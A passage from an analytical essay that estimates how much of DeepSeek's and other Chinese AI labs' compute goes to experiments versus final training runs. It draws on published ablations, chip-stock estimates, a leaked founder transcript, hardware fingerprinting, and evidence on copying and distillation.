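Even by the generous estimate above, the published tests of hyper-connections at all sizes probably took less than 4 percent as much compute as V4-Pro, while V3's published ablations took 13 to 19 percent as much as its final run. DeepSeek probably published less of its testing for V4 rather than doing less, since V4 changed more of the design. The company says that, to reduce risk, it kept many components that had passed preliminary tests, even though this made the architecture complicated. V4.1-Flash later simplified it, for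 instance by using one kind of compressed attention instead of two.

### Experiments during the final run

V3's pretraining went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. V4's loss jumped repeatedly, and DeepSeek needed the two poorly understood remedies described in the previous section. One of them, the cap on extreme values, came from OpenAI. Each expert multiplies two quantities together, and the cap keeps one between -10 and 10 and the other at or below 10. DeepSeek says it learned in its actual training runs how well the cap worked.

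The other remedy, routing with slightly older parameters, also means repeating some training, because the software first goes back a short way.

DeepSeek discovered these remedies during a final run, so that run's compute can't be divided neatly into discovery and execution. The usual compute estimate for V4-Pro also leaves out any training that DeepSeek had to repeat. At full batch size, V4-Pro processed 94.4 million tokens per step, which takes about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. If DeepSeek had to redo 1,000 steps, that would have taken 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is only 0.3 percent of the final run's compute but more than one of V3's small test runs used.

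DeepSeek doesn't report how many steps it repeated, and it can't tell which change made V4 less stable than V3. V4-Pro was larger and had a new optimizer, attention mechanism and connections, and any of these differences could have contributed. Other developers can now copy both remedies without having the same failures.

### What the published runs leave out

Adding up published experiments gives a lower bound on DeepSeek's spending, and the true figure could be many times higher.

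Failed ideas are the most obvious omission. Apart from the FP8 run that diverged, nearly all of V3's published tests are of components that went into the model. Suppose DeepSeek had tried four unsuccessful ideas for each of the three successful ones. If it had dropped all 12 after one small run each, they would have added compute equal to about 7 percent of V3's final run. If each had also reached the large test before failing, they would have added about 38 percent. There are signs that DeepSeek tried alternatives. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* mentions software that let the team quickly prototype different attention designs, but it describes only the designs the team chose.

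The papers also leave out tuning. Every published comparison uses a learning rate and other settings that somebody had to choose. DeepSeek saved some of this work by copying the strength of the older load-balancing penalty from V2 and a smaller version of that model. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning a new design can take hundreds of small runs.

Data work may be a larger omission. DeepSeek lists data ablations among the costs it left out of the $5.6 million, but the V3 ledger above contains none. These experiments could matter a great deal, since DeepSeek partly credits better training data for making V4.1-Flash about as good as V4-Pro at reasoning, programming and general knowledge before post-training. If V4.1-Flash used 16 billion active parameters for each of its 45 trillion training tokens, its pretraining took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro's. A follower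 who downloads the model still can't tell from it how DeepSeek selected the training text.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute. To improve V3's reasoning, DeepSeek trained it on answers from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. V3's cost table has no separate line for developing R1 or generating those answers.

The published figures also don't show how often DeepSeek repeated a run. A difference of 0.005 in the loss is small enough that a careful team might train each model several times to confirm it. Repeating each of V3's 12 published runs once would double their total compute to 38 percent of the final run's.

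For these reasons, the 13 to 19 percent is weak evidence of how DeepSeek divided its research budget. If V3's final run used only a tenth of DeepSeek's R&D compute, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, everything else would have used nine times as much compute as the final run. The published ablations would then account for about 2 percent of that other compute.

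## How much compute DeepSeek had for research

The experiments in DeepSeek's papers give only a minimum for its research compute. To get a maximum, we can estimate how many chips the company had and subtract the time used for final training runs from the chips' total available time.

V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so it lasted

2,788,000 / 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours,

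which is about 57 days, or 16 percent of a year. The cluster could supply 17.9 million GPU hours in a full year. V3 left 15.2 million of them for experiments, other models and serving users, which is enough to train V3 five more times. The ablations that DeepSeek published for V3 would have used only 2 to 3 percent of that remaining time.

DeepSeek also released V2 in 2024. Training V2 at V3's speed would have taken another 17 days on the same cluster. It probably took longer, because V3's training used faster 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, the cluster would have been free for roughly four-fifths of the year, and DeepSeek almost certainly had other chips.

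### Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chips

The best-known estimate, from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, is that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeek Debates* counts about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s among them. The other 30,000 would have to be H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules. The report also mentions orders for many more H20s, so it isn't clear how many had arrived. DeepSeek shared all these chips with its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

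They base the count on their firm's own model of the chip market, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. According to *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, that sum covers 60,000 chips. The extra 10,000 are probably the older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021.

The $1.6 billion is the price of all the servers, while DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 is the rent for some of them for two months, so the two figures are consistent. At an average of $27,000 per chip, V3's cluster would account for only about $55 million of the $1.6 billion.

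Counting chips also exaggerates how much computing DeepSeek could do. A better unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calculates by comparing each chip's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. The H800 is as fast as the H100 by this measure. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 and an A100 as about 0.32. SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hopper chips then come to

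10,000 + 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 24,500 H100-equivalents,

and the A100s bring the total to about 27,700.

*DeepSeek interview* (2025), an anonymous set of notes posted online the same month, gives a much lower estimate. It rejects the figure of 50,000 and lists only 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, or about 6,200 H100-equivalents. The notes cite public information and assume that DeepSeek bought nothing that broke the export rules, so the count omits any purchases that never became public.

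### The leaked transcript

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have given a figure in a closed online meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. One full version is *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting").

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's questions. Bloomberg had not verified the text, but its reporting suggests that the transcript was not a complete invention. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek paused a later funding round partly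 because the online reports had frustrated Liang.

The wording of the transcript is less reliable than the evidence that the meeting happened. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), dates the meeting to 20 May. It warns that software transcribed the speech and AI tidied the result, so names and numbers may be wrong, and it had not checked the text against a recording. Some mistakes are visible, such as an investor asking about reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS", which are probably mishearings of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models.

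According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had chips equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H series. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and more were on the way. He gave the number twice, so a transcription error is less likely. He didn't define the unit, but he presumably meant the H100 or H800.

If most of the 20,000 H100-equivalents arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then, which is less than half of the 24,500 that SemiAnalysis estimated for January 2025. The two totals are close, but they are 16 months apart. Leaving out the H20s doesn't remove the discrepancy, because the H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate alone come to 20,000.

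Both figures could be roughly right if they cover different chips. SemiAnalysis included everything that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and perhaps some chips on order, while Liang may have counted only what DeepSeek had for itself. Liang was in a better position to know, but he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed money for chips, which gave him a reason to understate how many it had. His figure still seems more likely for the chips available to DeepSeek's researchers in 2025, and it is compatible with the anonymous estimate of about 6,200.

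Liang also mentioned 16,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* gives a slightly less favorable ratio, which makes them equal to 3,100 to 3,600. The Huawei chips probably aren't part of the 20,000, because he expected Huawei to start shipping its large 950 systems only in the second half of the year. By his account, they would be enough to train a model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next one.

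### What Liang said about research

In the transcript, Liang blames a lack of compute for nearly every gap between DeepSeek and the American laboratories. He thinks China has just as many clever people, but its researchers are weaker overall because they can run fewer experiments. His reasoning resembles Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

Liang estimated that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said training a model that size would take 50,000 GB300s (a type of Blackwell chip) or 200,000 Huawei 950s, and stressed that this didn't include research. DeepSeek couldn't afford such a run even with all the money from its funding round. The round was worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.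 Liang said a developer could force through the run with fewer chips, but then couldn't do enough research beforehand. DeepSeek therefore planned to keep experimenting with models that had tens of billions of active parameters, where he said it still had a lot to work out, and then move up to about 150 billion.

These remarks support the view that discovery needs large experiments, but a rough calculation suggests that the final run would be a bigger obstacle than the tests. Suppose DeepSeek trained a model with 800 billion active parameters on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. The run would take

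6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the new model's final run would fully occupy 20,000 H100-equivalents for almost nine months. If each large test took the same share of the final run's compute as in V3's ablations, one test would occupy all 20,000 chips for five to nine days, and testing three components, with a baseline for each, would take one to two months. Research would use more compute than the final run only if DeepSeek had many more ideas to test at that size than it published for V3.

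Another of Liang's remarks seems to support the opposite view. An investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its resources between catching up with rival coding models and working on continual learning, the unsolved problem of getting a model to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Liang answered that this kind of open-ended research needs very few chips because it depends on ideas. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can try.

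This remark is weak evidence that reasoning research takes little compute, because it may not be about reasoning. The question was about continual learning, and the "CoT" that begins the answer may be another mishearing. "CoT" is the usual abbreviation for chain-of-thought reasoning, so some readers have taken the remark as a comment about reasoning, and an English version, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, has Liang talking about "CoT-style free research".

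It is even weaker evidence about pretraining. In the Chinese text, Liang adds that tuning models, building and releasing them, and running experiments on their efficiency do take resources, but the English version omits this sentence. Efficiency experiments count as discovery compute, so on this point he agrees with those who think discovery takes a lot of compute. He distinguishes having an idea, which takes few chips, from finding out how well it works.

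Liang was more encouraging about being a follower, which gives a company more time and some known techniques to work with, so it can look for cleverer methods. His estimates of DeepSeek's lag ranged from six months to two years within the same remarks, and he said the company had stayed that close with a twentieth of the Americans' compute. The difference may be larger when DeepSeek is compared with OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. That half is more than 40 times Liang's figure for DeepSeek's whole stock in May 2026.

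Liang also said that DeepSeek wants others to reproduce its work and would explain how to anyone who couldn't, including competitors. Yet he complained that China has too many companies building large models, each doing the same work with a small share of the chips. If he is right, open publication hasn't stopped Chinese developers from duplicating much of one another's spending.

### Traces of Blackwell chips

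In November 2026, new evidence about DeepSeek's hardware came from its models. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of that pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes recovering these traces from published models and searching about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for a match.

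DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper chips, as expected. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. All four are Blackwell chips that require a US licence for export to China. The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. With that many combinations, the best match expected by chance is about 8 standard deviations. The group found six Blackwell matches across four Chinese companies, and the strongest evidence for each was at least 49 standard deviations. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

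A match shows only which chip created the starting numbers. Unemployment Labs infers, without claiming to prove, that the same kind of chip did the training. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same traces, but the group ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for V4-Pro. Its analysis doesn't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules.

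The analysis also doesn't measure DeepSeek's total stock of chips. The group uses the size of each model and its training text to estimate how many chips training required. It estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000 chips, and that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

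A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the best estimate for V4-Pro is 4,600 to 5,800 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, when most of the 20,000 in Liang's count were new or still on their way. If DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries, training V4-Pro would have occupied around half of them or more, leaving little room for large experiments during those months. Liang's count may not include any chips DeepSeek used at somebody else's data center, although he said that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters.

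### The share that went to final runs

To estimate the share of DeepSeek's total chip time that went to final runs, the table divides the hours those runs took by the hours that each estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock could supply in a year. At V3's speed, V2 and V3 together took about 3.6 million H100-equivalent hours in 2024. V3.2's continued training, V4-Flash and V4-Pro took about 10 million hours, most of it probably in the year before V4's release in April 2026. The transcript implies that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents before the new deliveries, and the row with 5,000 assumes that three-quarters of the 20,000 were new.

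| Period and estimate of the stock | H100-equivalents | Hours in a year | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, V3's cluster only | 2,048 | 18 million | 20% |
| 2024, anonymous low estimate | 6,200 | 54 million | 7% |
| 2024, SemiAnalysis | 27,700 | 243 million | 1.5% |
| Year to April 2026, transcript, low | 5,000 | 44 million | 23% |
| Year to April 2026, transcript, high | 10,000 | 88 million | 11% |
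| Year to April 2026, SemiAnalysis's total unchanged | 27,700 | 243 million | 4% |

These shares are too low because they count every chip as available for research and training all year. Some chips served users, High-Flyer used some, and some must have been idle. If half of all chip time was unavailable for these reasons, final runs took between 3 and 46 percent of the rest, double the original shares. A follower that copied most of its methods should be near the top of that range, but the range also includes the estimate of one-tenth for OpenAI.

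The assumed number of chips matters most. Using SemiAnalysis's total instead of V3's cluster reduces the share for 2024 by a factor of 13, while assuming that half the chip time went to other uses only doubles it.

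## What followers still pay for after copying

If a follower could copy everything it needed, it would run few experiments, and final training runs would use most of its R&D compute. In the invented example of copying, the final run took 53 percent of the leader's compute and 90 percent of the follower's. DeepSeek's actual share is too uncertain to test this prediction. But two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

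### The share of spending that goes to final runs

Denain and Wu took each company's R&D compute spending from its listing documents and separately estimated the cost of its final runs. To do this, they converted the FLOP used to train each released model into H800 hours and multiplied by a rental price. Because companies pay for training before they release a model, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from their shares.

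| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The two Chinese shares have wide error ranges. Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. An operation at the slow, expensive end of those ranges costs 4.7 times as much as one at the fast, cheap end. To test how much this uncertainty affects the result, they drew 50,000 random combinations, using the same speed and price for every model within each draw. An error in the assumed speed or price would therefore move the MiniMax and Z.ai shares in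 the same direction, so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than either figure alone.

The shares also measure spending, while the argument about discovery is about operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, final runs would make up about 18 percent of OpenAI's operations, 37 percent of MiniMax's and 22 percent of Z.ai's, all still far below 90 percent.

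MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as the copying argument predicts, but much of the difference comes from one product, the video generator Hailuo. MiniMax hadn't published enough about the Hailuo 02 model for a proper estimate, so Denain and Wu put its training cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They thought this range reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, and is then close to OpenAI's.

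That correction goes too far, as Denain and Wu point out, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the total. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much compute those experiments used. In August 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that text models were getting about four times the training resources of video models, according to an article on the Chinese business site Yicai (刘 2026, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*). If the same ratio held in 2025, so that a fifth of the R&D compute went to video, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 15 percent. If a third went to video, in line with revenue, the share would be about 18 percent. MiniMax may therefore still fit the prediction, but less clearly than 22.6 percent suggests.

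Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern. Its share of 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's, even though Z.ai had a far smaller budget and plenty of published work to learn from. The true share may be lower, since the $216 million covers only computing services Z.ai bought from others and leaves out research on its own hardware.

Copying may still have saved Z.ai money, even though the final run took a low share of its compute. A company that skips 50 experiments because someone else has published the results may spend the savings on 50 different ones, so its share stays the same while its models improve. But the figures do show that these followers didn't simply read about a method and put nearly all their compute into a final run.

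Newer disclosures show how large the gap in research budgets has become. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), required for a US stock listing, on 26 October. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Less than a third is estimated to have gone on serving customers, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for other uses. MiniMax's entire R&D expenses for the same six months, including salaries, were $297 million (卜, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

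These figures separate research from serving customers but don't split research into final runs and experiments. Neither does Epoch AI's spending breakdown for 2025, which implies that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, 79 percent of MiniMax's and 95 percent of Z.ai's. The Anthropic figures are rough because they come from press reports. The Chinese companies' shares are higher mostly because they had so few customers to serve.

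### What Moonshot copied from DeepSeek-V3

A model whose developer openly reused someone else's design can help identify the experiments a follower skipped, which spending totals can't do. One example is Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released V3. The Kimi K2 technical report compares the two designs.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
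| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |

Moonshot also kept DeepSeek's memory-saving attention. It dropped a rule that sorts experts into groups and limits how many groups a token can use, and it replaced AdamW with Muon.

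Soon after the release, one of Moonshot's engineers explained on the Chinese forum Zhihu why K2 copied V3's architecture. Before training K2, the company had tested many alternative designs in experiments at several sizes, and none had clearly beaten V3's. Moonshot was already using Muon and a larger parameter count, neither of which it had tried at this scale, and the team didn't want to add a third change without a good reason. Someone who compared only the finished models would miss these experiments and conclude that Moonshot had done almost no work to arrive at its architecture.

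Moonshot ran experiments on the parts it changed, including the attention heads. To choose the number of experts, it fitted scaling laws to models with different ratios of total to active experts. The ratio is 32 in DeepSeek's V3 and 48 in Moonshot's K2. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with the higher ratio needed less compute, by a factor of 1.15. Moonshot weighed this modest gain against the difficulty of spreading more experts across its chips.

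Moonshot didn't adopt everything DeepSeek had published. In preliminary tests, it saw signs that 8-bit arithmetic might make the model worse, so it used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results. It also rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for keeping chips busy when a model is split among them. DualPipe keeps two copies of the parameters, which would have taken too much memory for a model with a trillion of them.

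Copying still saved Moonshot a lot of compute. Moonshot first tested the copied architecture at a sizeable scale in Moonlight, a model it was training anyway to test Muon. That run used a tenth of the compute of V2, the model in which DeepSeek had first tried its attention and expert designs together at scale. By then, V3 had shown that the architecture worked at about the size Moonshot planned.

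### Sparse attention at Z.ai

Z.ai copied one component, DeepSeek's sparse attention, and published enough detail to compare the compute involved. Its model GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Z.ai followed DeepSeek's procedure for V3.2 and added sparse attention to a model it had already trained.

According to the GLM-5 technical report, the main stage took 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. By the usual estimate, that is

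6 × 40 billion × 20 billion = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about a 44th of what DeepSeek used. Z.ai found this was enough to match the model's earlier performance. The two numbers aren't a clean measure of what copying saves, since DeepSeek may have continued the training for other benefits. But DeepSeek couldn't have known beforehand how little would do, and Z.ai could at least start from a procedure that worked.

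Z.ai also tested several kinds of attention that need less compute in a 9-billion-parameter model and found that they lost accuracy on long texts. Later, during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, the fast code that picked the highest-scoring tokens didn't always pick the same ones when run twice on the same input, and training broke down after a few steps. Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always gives the same answer. Followers typically have to solve problems like this. The published idea was sound, but the difficulty lay in a software detail that few people would think to put in a paper.

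DeepSeek developed the designs that K2 and GLM-5 copied, and it had far less compute than the American companies. Followers therefore copy some designs from other followers, which weakens the claim that only leaders have enough compute to validate new ones. K2 and GLM-5 also provide little evidence about how easily a follower could copy OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company publishes recipes of this kind.

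### What a recipe leaves out

Training data is usually the largest gap. Moonshot, for instance, had a language model reword useful texts so that K2 could learn more from them without seeing the same sentences again. In one test, a model trained with ten passes over the original text answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9 percent after one pass over ten reworded versions. A follower can copy this idea but still has to find good source texts, write the instructions for the rewording model, check that the new versions are accurate, and pay to generate them.

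Hyperparameters are easier to copy, as long as the follower keeps the design they belong to. Otherwise it has to tune them again.

Some companies also publish infrastructure code. In February 2025, DeepSeek released several of the programs it used to train and run V3, including DualPipe. But such code suits one developer's chips and network, so followers have to adapt and maintain it. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all recruiting for their own data centers. Moonshot also wanted people to combine rented and self-built computing.

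The same postings hint at a difference in know-how. Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American developers asked for 5.5. Part of the gap reflects China's custom of hiring straight from universities, and the gap narrows to 3.4 years against 5.5 among postings that give a number. Still, a company that hires experienced people gets some of the knowledge that recipes omit, because those people remember what went wrong in their last job.

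Labs rarely publish their failed attempts. Moonshot's report doesn't list the designs that failed to beat V3's, so another follower could spend compute testing the same ones.

### What changes when everything is public

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, deliberately fills most of these gaps. It released Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training text, code, training logs and saved versions of the models from different stages. A follower can see what Ai2 did and repeat any part of it.

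Saved versions of partly trained models let developers run some experiments with much less compute. To judge a new source of data, Ai2 took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model and continued its training on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It compared the result with a model that had seen only web text. Each run takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a model of the same size from scratch on Olmo 3's roughly 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 590 times as much. Anyone can download the partly trained model and run the short test, while a developer with only a written recipe would first have to train a model to that point.

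Followers still have to pay for execution. Ai2 estimated that producing the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip hour. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, that figure leaves out the earlier experiments. Ai2 did measure development for a previous series of models, and *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that it emitted about half as much carbon as training the released models. If emissions are roughly proportional to compute, final runs used about two-thirds of the total, several times the share at OpenAI or Z.ai.

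This is the highest share anyone has measured for a language-model developer, and that developer, Ai2, works almost entirely in the open. It is limited evidence, though, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and Ai2 had no commercial products to develop alongside them. A public recipe for a small model also doesn't show whether the same data and settings would suit a model trained with 100 times the compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models, which is one reason to doubt that the recipe would transfer.

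### Starting from somebody else's model

A follower that can't rebuild a model may be able to start from it. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2, and users soon worked out that it was based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute in the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor thus avoided pretraining and the discovery behind it, but by this account its own training still used about three times as much compute as the base.

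It also had to accept the size and most of the architecture that Moonshot chose. A company in this position that wants a better base model has to wait for another developer to release one or do the pretraining itself.

Distillation works even when the stronger model is closed, because the follower needs only its outputs. (In the original, stricter sense, distillation means training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to all possible next words, which generally aren't available for closed models.) The best-documented evidence for the several-fold saving that Ho expects is an experiment in which DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own reasoning model, R1.

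The scores below are from Ho. The compute column is estimated from the usual formula and the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5. R1 itself is built on DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Pretraining compute relative to V3 | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 105% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
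| Qwen student, 14 billion | 46% | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 23% | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 5% | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Learning from R1's examples took very little compute. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so training the largest student on them once took about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/4,500 of the compute used to pretrain it. But pretraining that student had taken slightly more compute than pretraining V3, and the student still scored below R1 on all three tests. The smaller students had taken less compute to pretrain, but they fell further below R1. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25 percent, the smallest student scored not far above chance.

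The size of the saving depends heavily on the test. Ho estimates a saving of several times on GPQA and of hundreds of times or more on MATH, compared with Qwen models that hadn't learned from R1. He finds the difference suspicious. One likely reason for the gap is that DeepSeek built the two smallest students from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained on a lot of extra mathematics.

Ho therefore looks for savings that hold across many tests. Olmo 3, which learned partly from other models' outputs, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the training compute. Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the savings from copying, because Ai2 had also made other improvements. His other example is OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which probably have several times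 fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall.

Neither example measures how much a follower saves by distilling a competitor's model. Ai2 is not trying to match the frontier, and OpenAI has full access to its own teacher model. A competitor has to collect outputs through an ordinary account, and the leader can block that account or keep its best model private. The student model also needs its own reinforcement learning to get good at tasks where it has to act and correct mistakes. A several-fold saving is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it.

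Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models, and said MiniMax alone had made more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Ho estimates that 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each would give 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models, but less than 1 percent of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2. That much data could help a lot with post-training, but it can't replace pretraining.

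In September 2026 the US government took up the complaint. The Next Web reported that three security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as an ordinary technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

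The more relevant dispute is over how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason the Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one reason among several. Neither side offered a measurement. Traces in the models don't settle the question either. GLM-5, for example, often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu put little weight on this because the web is full of text that Claude wrote, and Z.ai may have collected some of it for training.

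If the American official is right, a small gap in benchmark scores is weak evidence that followers have matched the leaders' pretraining methods. A model can learn good answers from a competitor's model even if its own pretraining is still several times less efficient.

### Unpublished methods and the open-weight lag

OpenAI stopped publishing recipes for its main models in March 2023, when its GPT-4 report left out the architecture, the data and the training compute. The other leading American labs now disclose nearly as little about pretraining.

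In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that on well-specified tasks the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers, so readers can't check it.

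Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could save time by learning what it knows, as the copying argument assumes. But companies have other reasons to protect their secrets, and the redacted material may be more about how Anthropic uses AI in research than about pretraining methods.

Followers don't seem to have fallen much further behind since 2023, though one would expect them to have if they depended mainly on leaders' publications. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, and in April 2026 Ho described the lag as roughly constant. The newest measurement, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. In that field, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The October 2025 and October 2026 results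 measure different skills, so they don't show that the lag has doubled. Both also compare released models, and leaders often finish a model well before they release it.

A lag by itself can't show how followers kept up. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold each year and its methods become three times as efficient, so that its effective compute grows twelvefold. A follower 6.5 months behind then has

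12^(6.5/12) ≈ 3.8

times less effective compute than the leader. Very different followers could be in that position:

| Follower's training compute | Efficiency of its methods | Saving from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 times less than the leader's | Equal to the leader's | None |
| 2.1 times less | 1.8 times worse, like the leader's 6.5 months ago | None |
| 10 times less | Equal to the leader's | 2.6-fold |

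Even if outsiders knew which row was right, they wouldn't know where the follower's methods came from. The follower in the first row might have copied every method on the day the leader began using it, or its researchers might have found the same methods independently. In the second row, the 6.5-month delay could be the time the follower needs to hear about a method and get it working, or the time until it has enough compute to discover the method itself.

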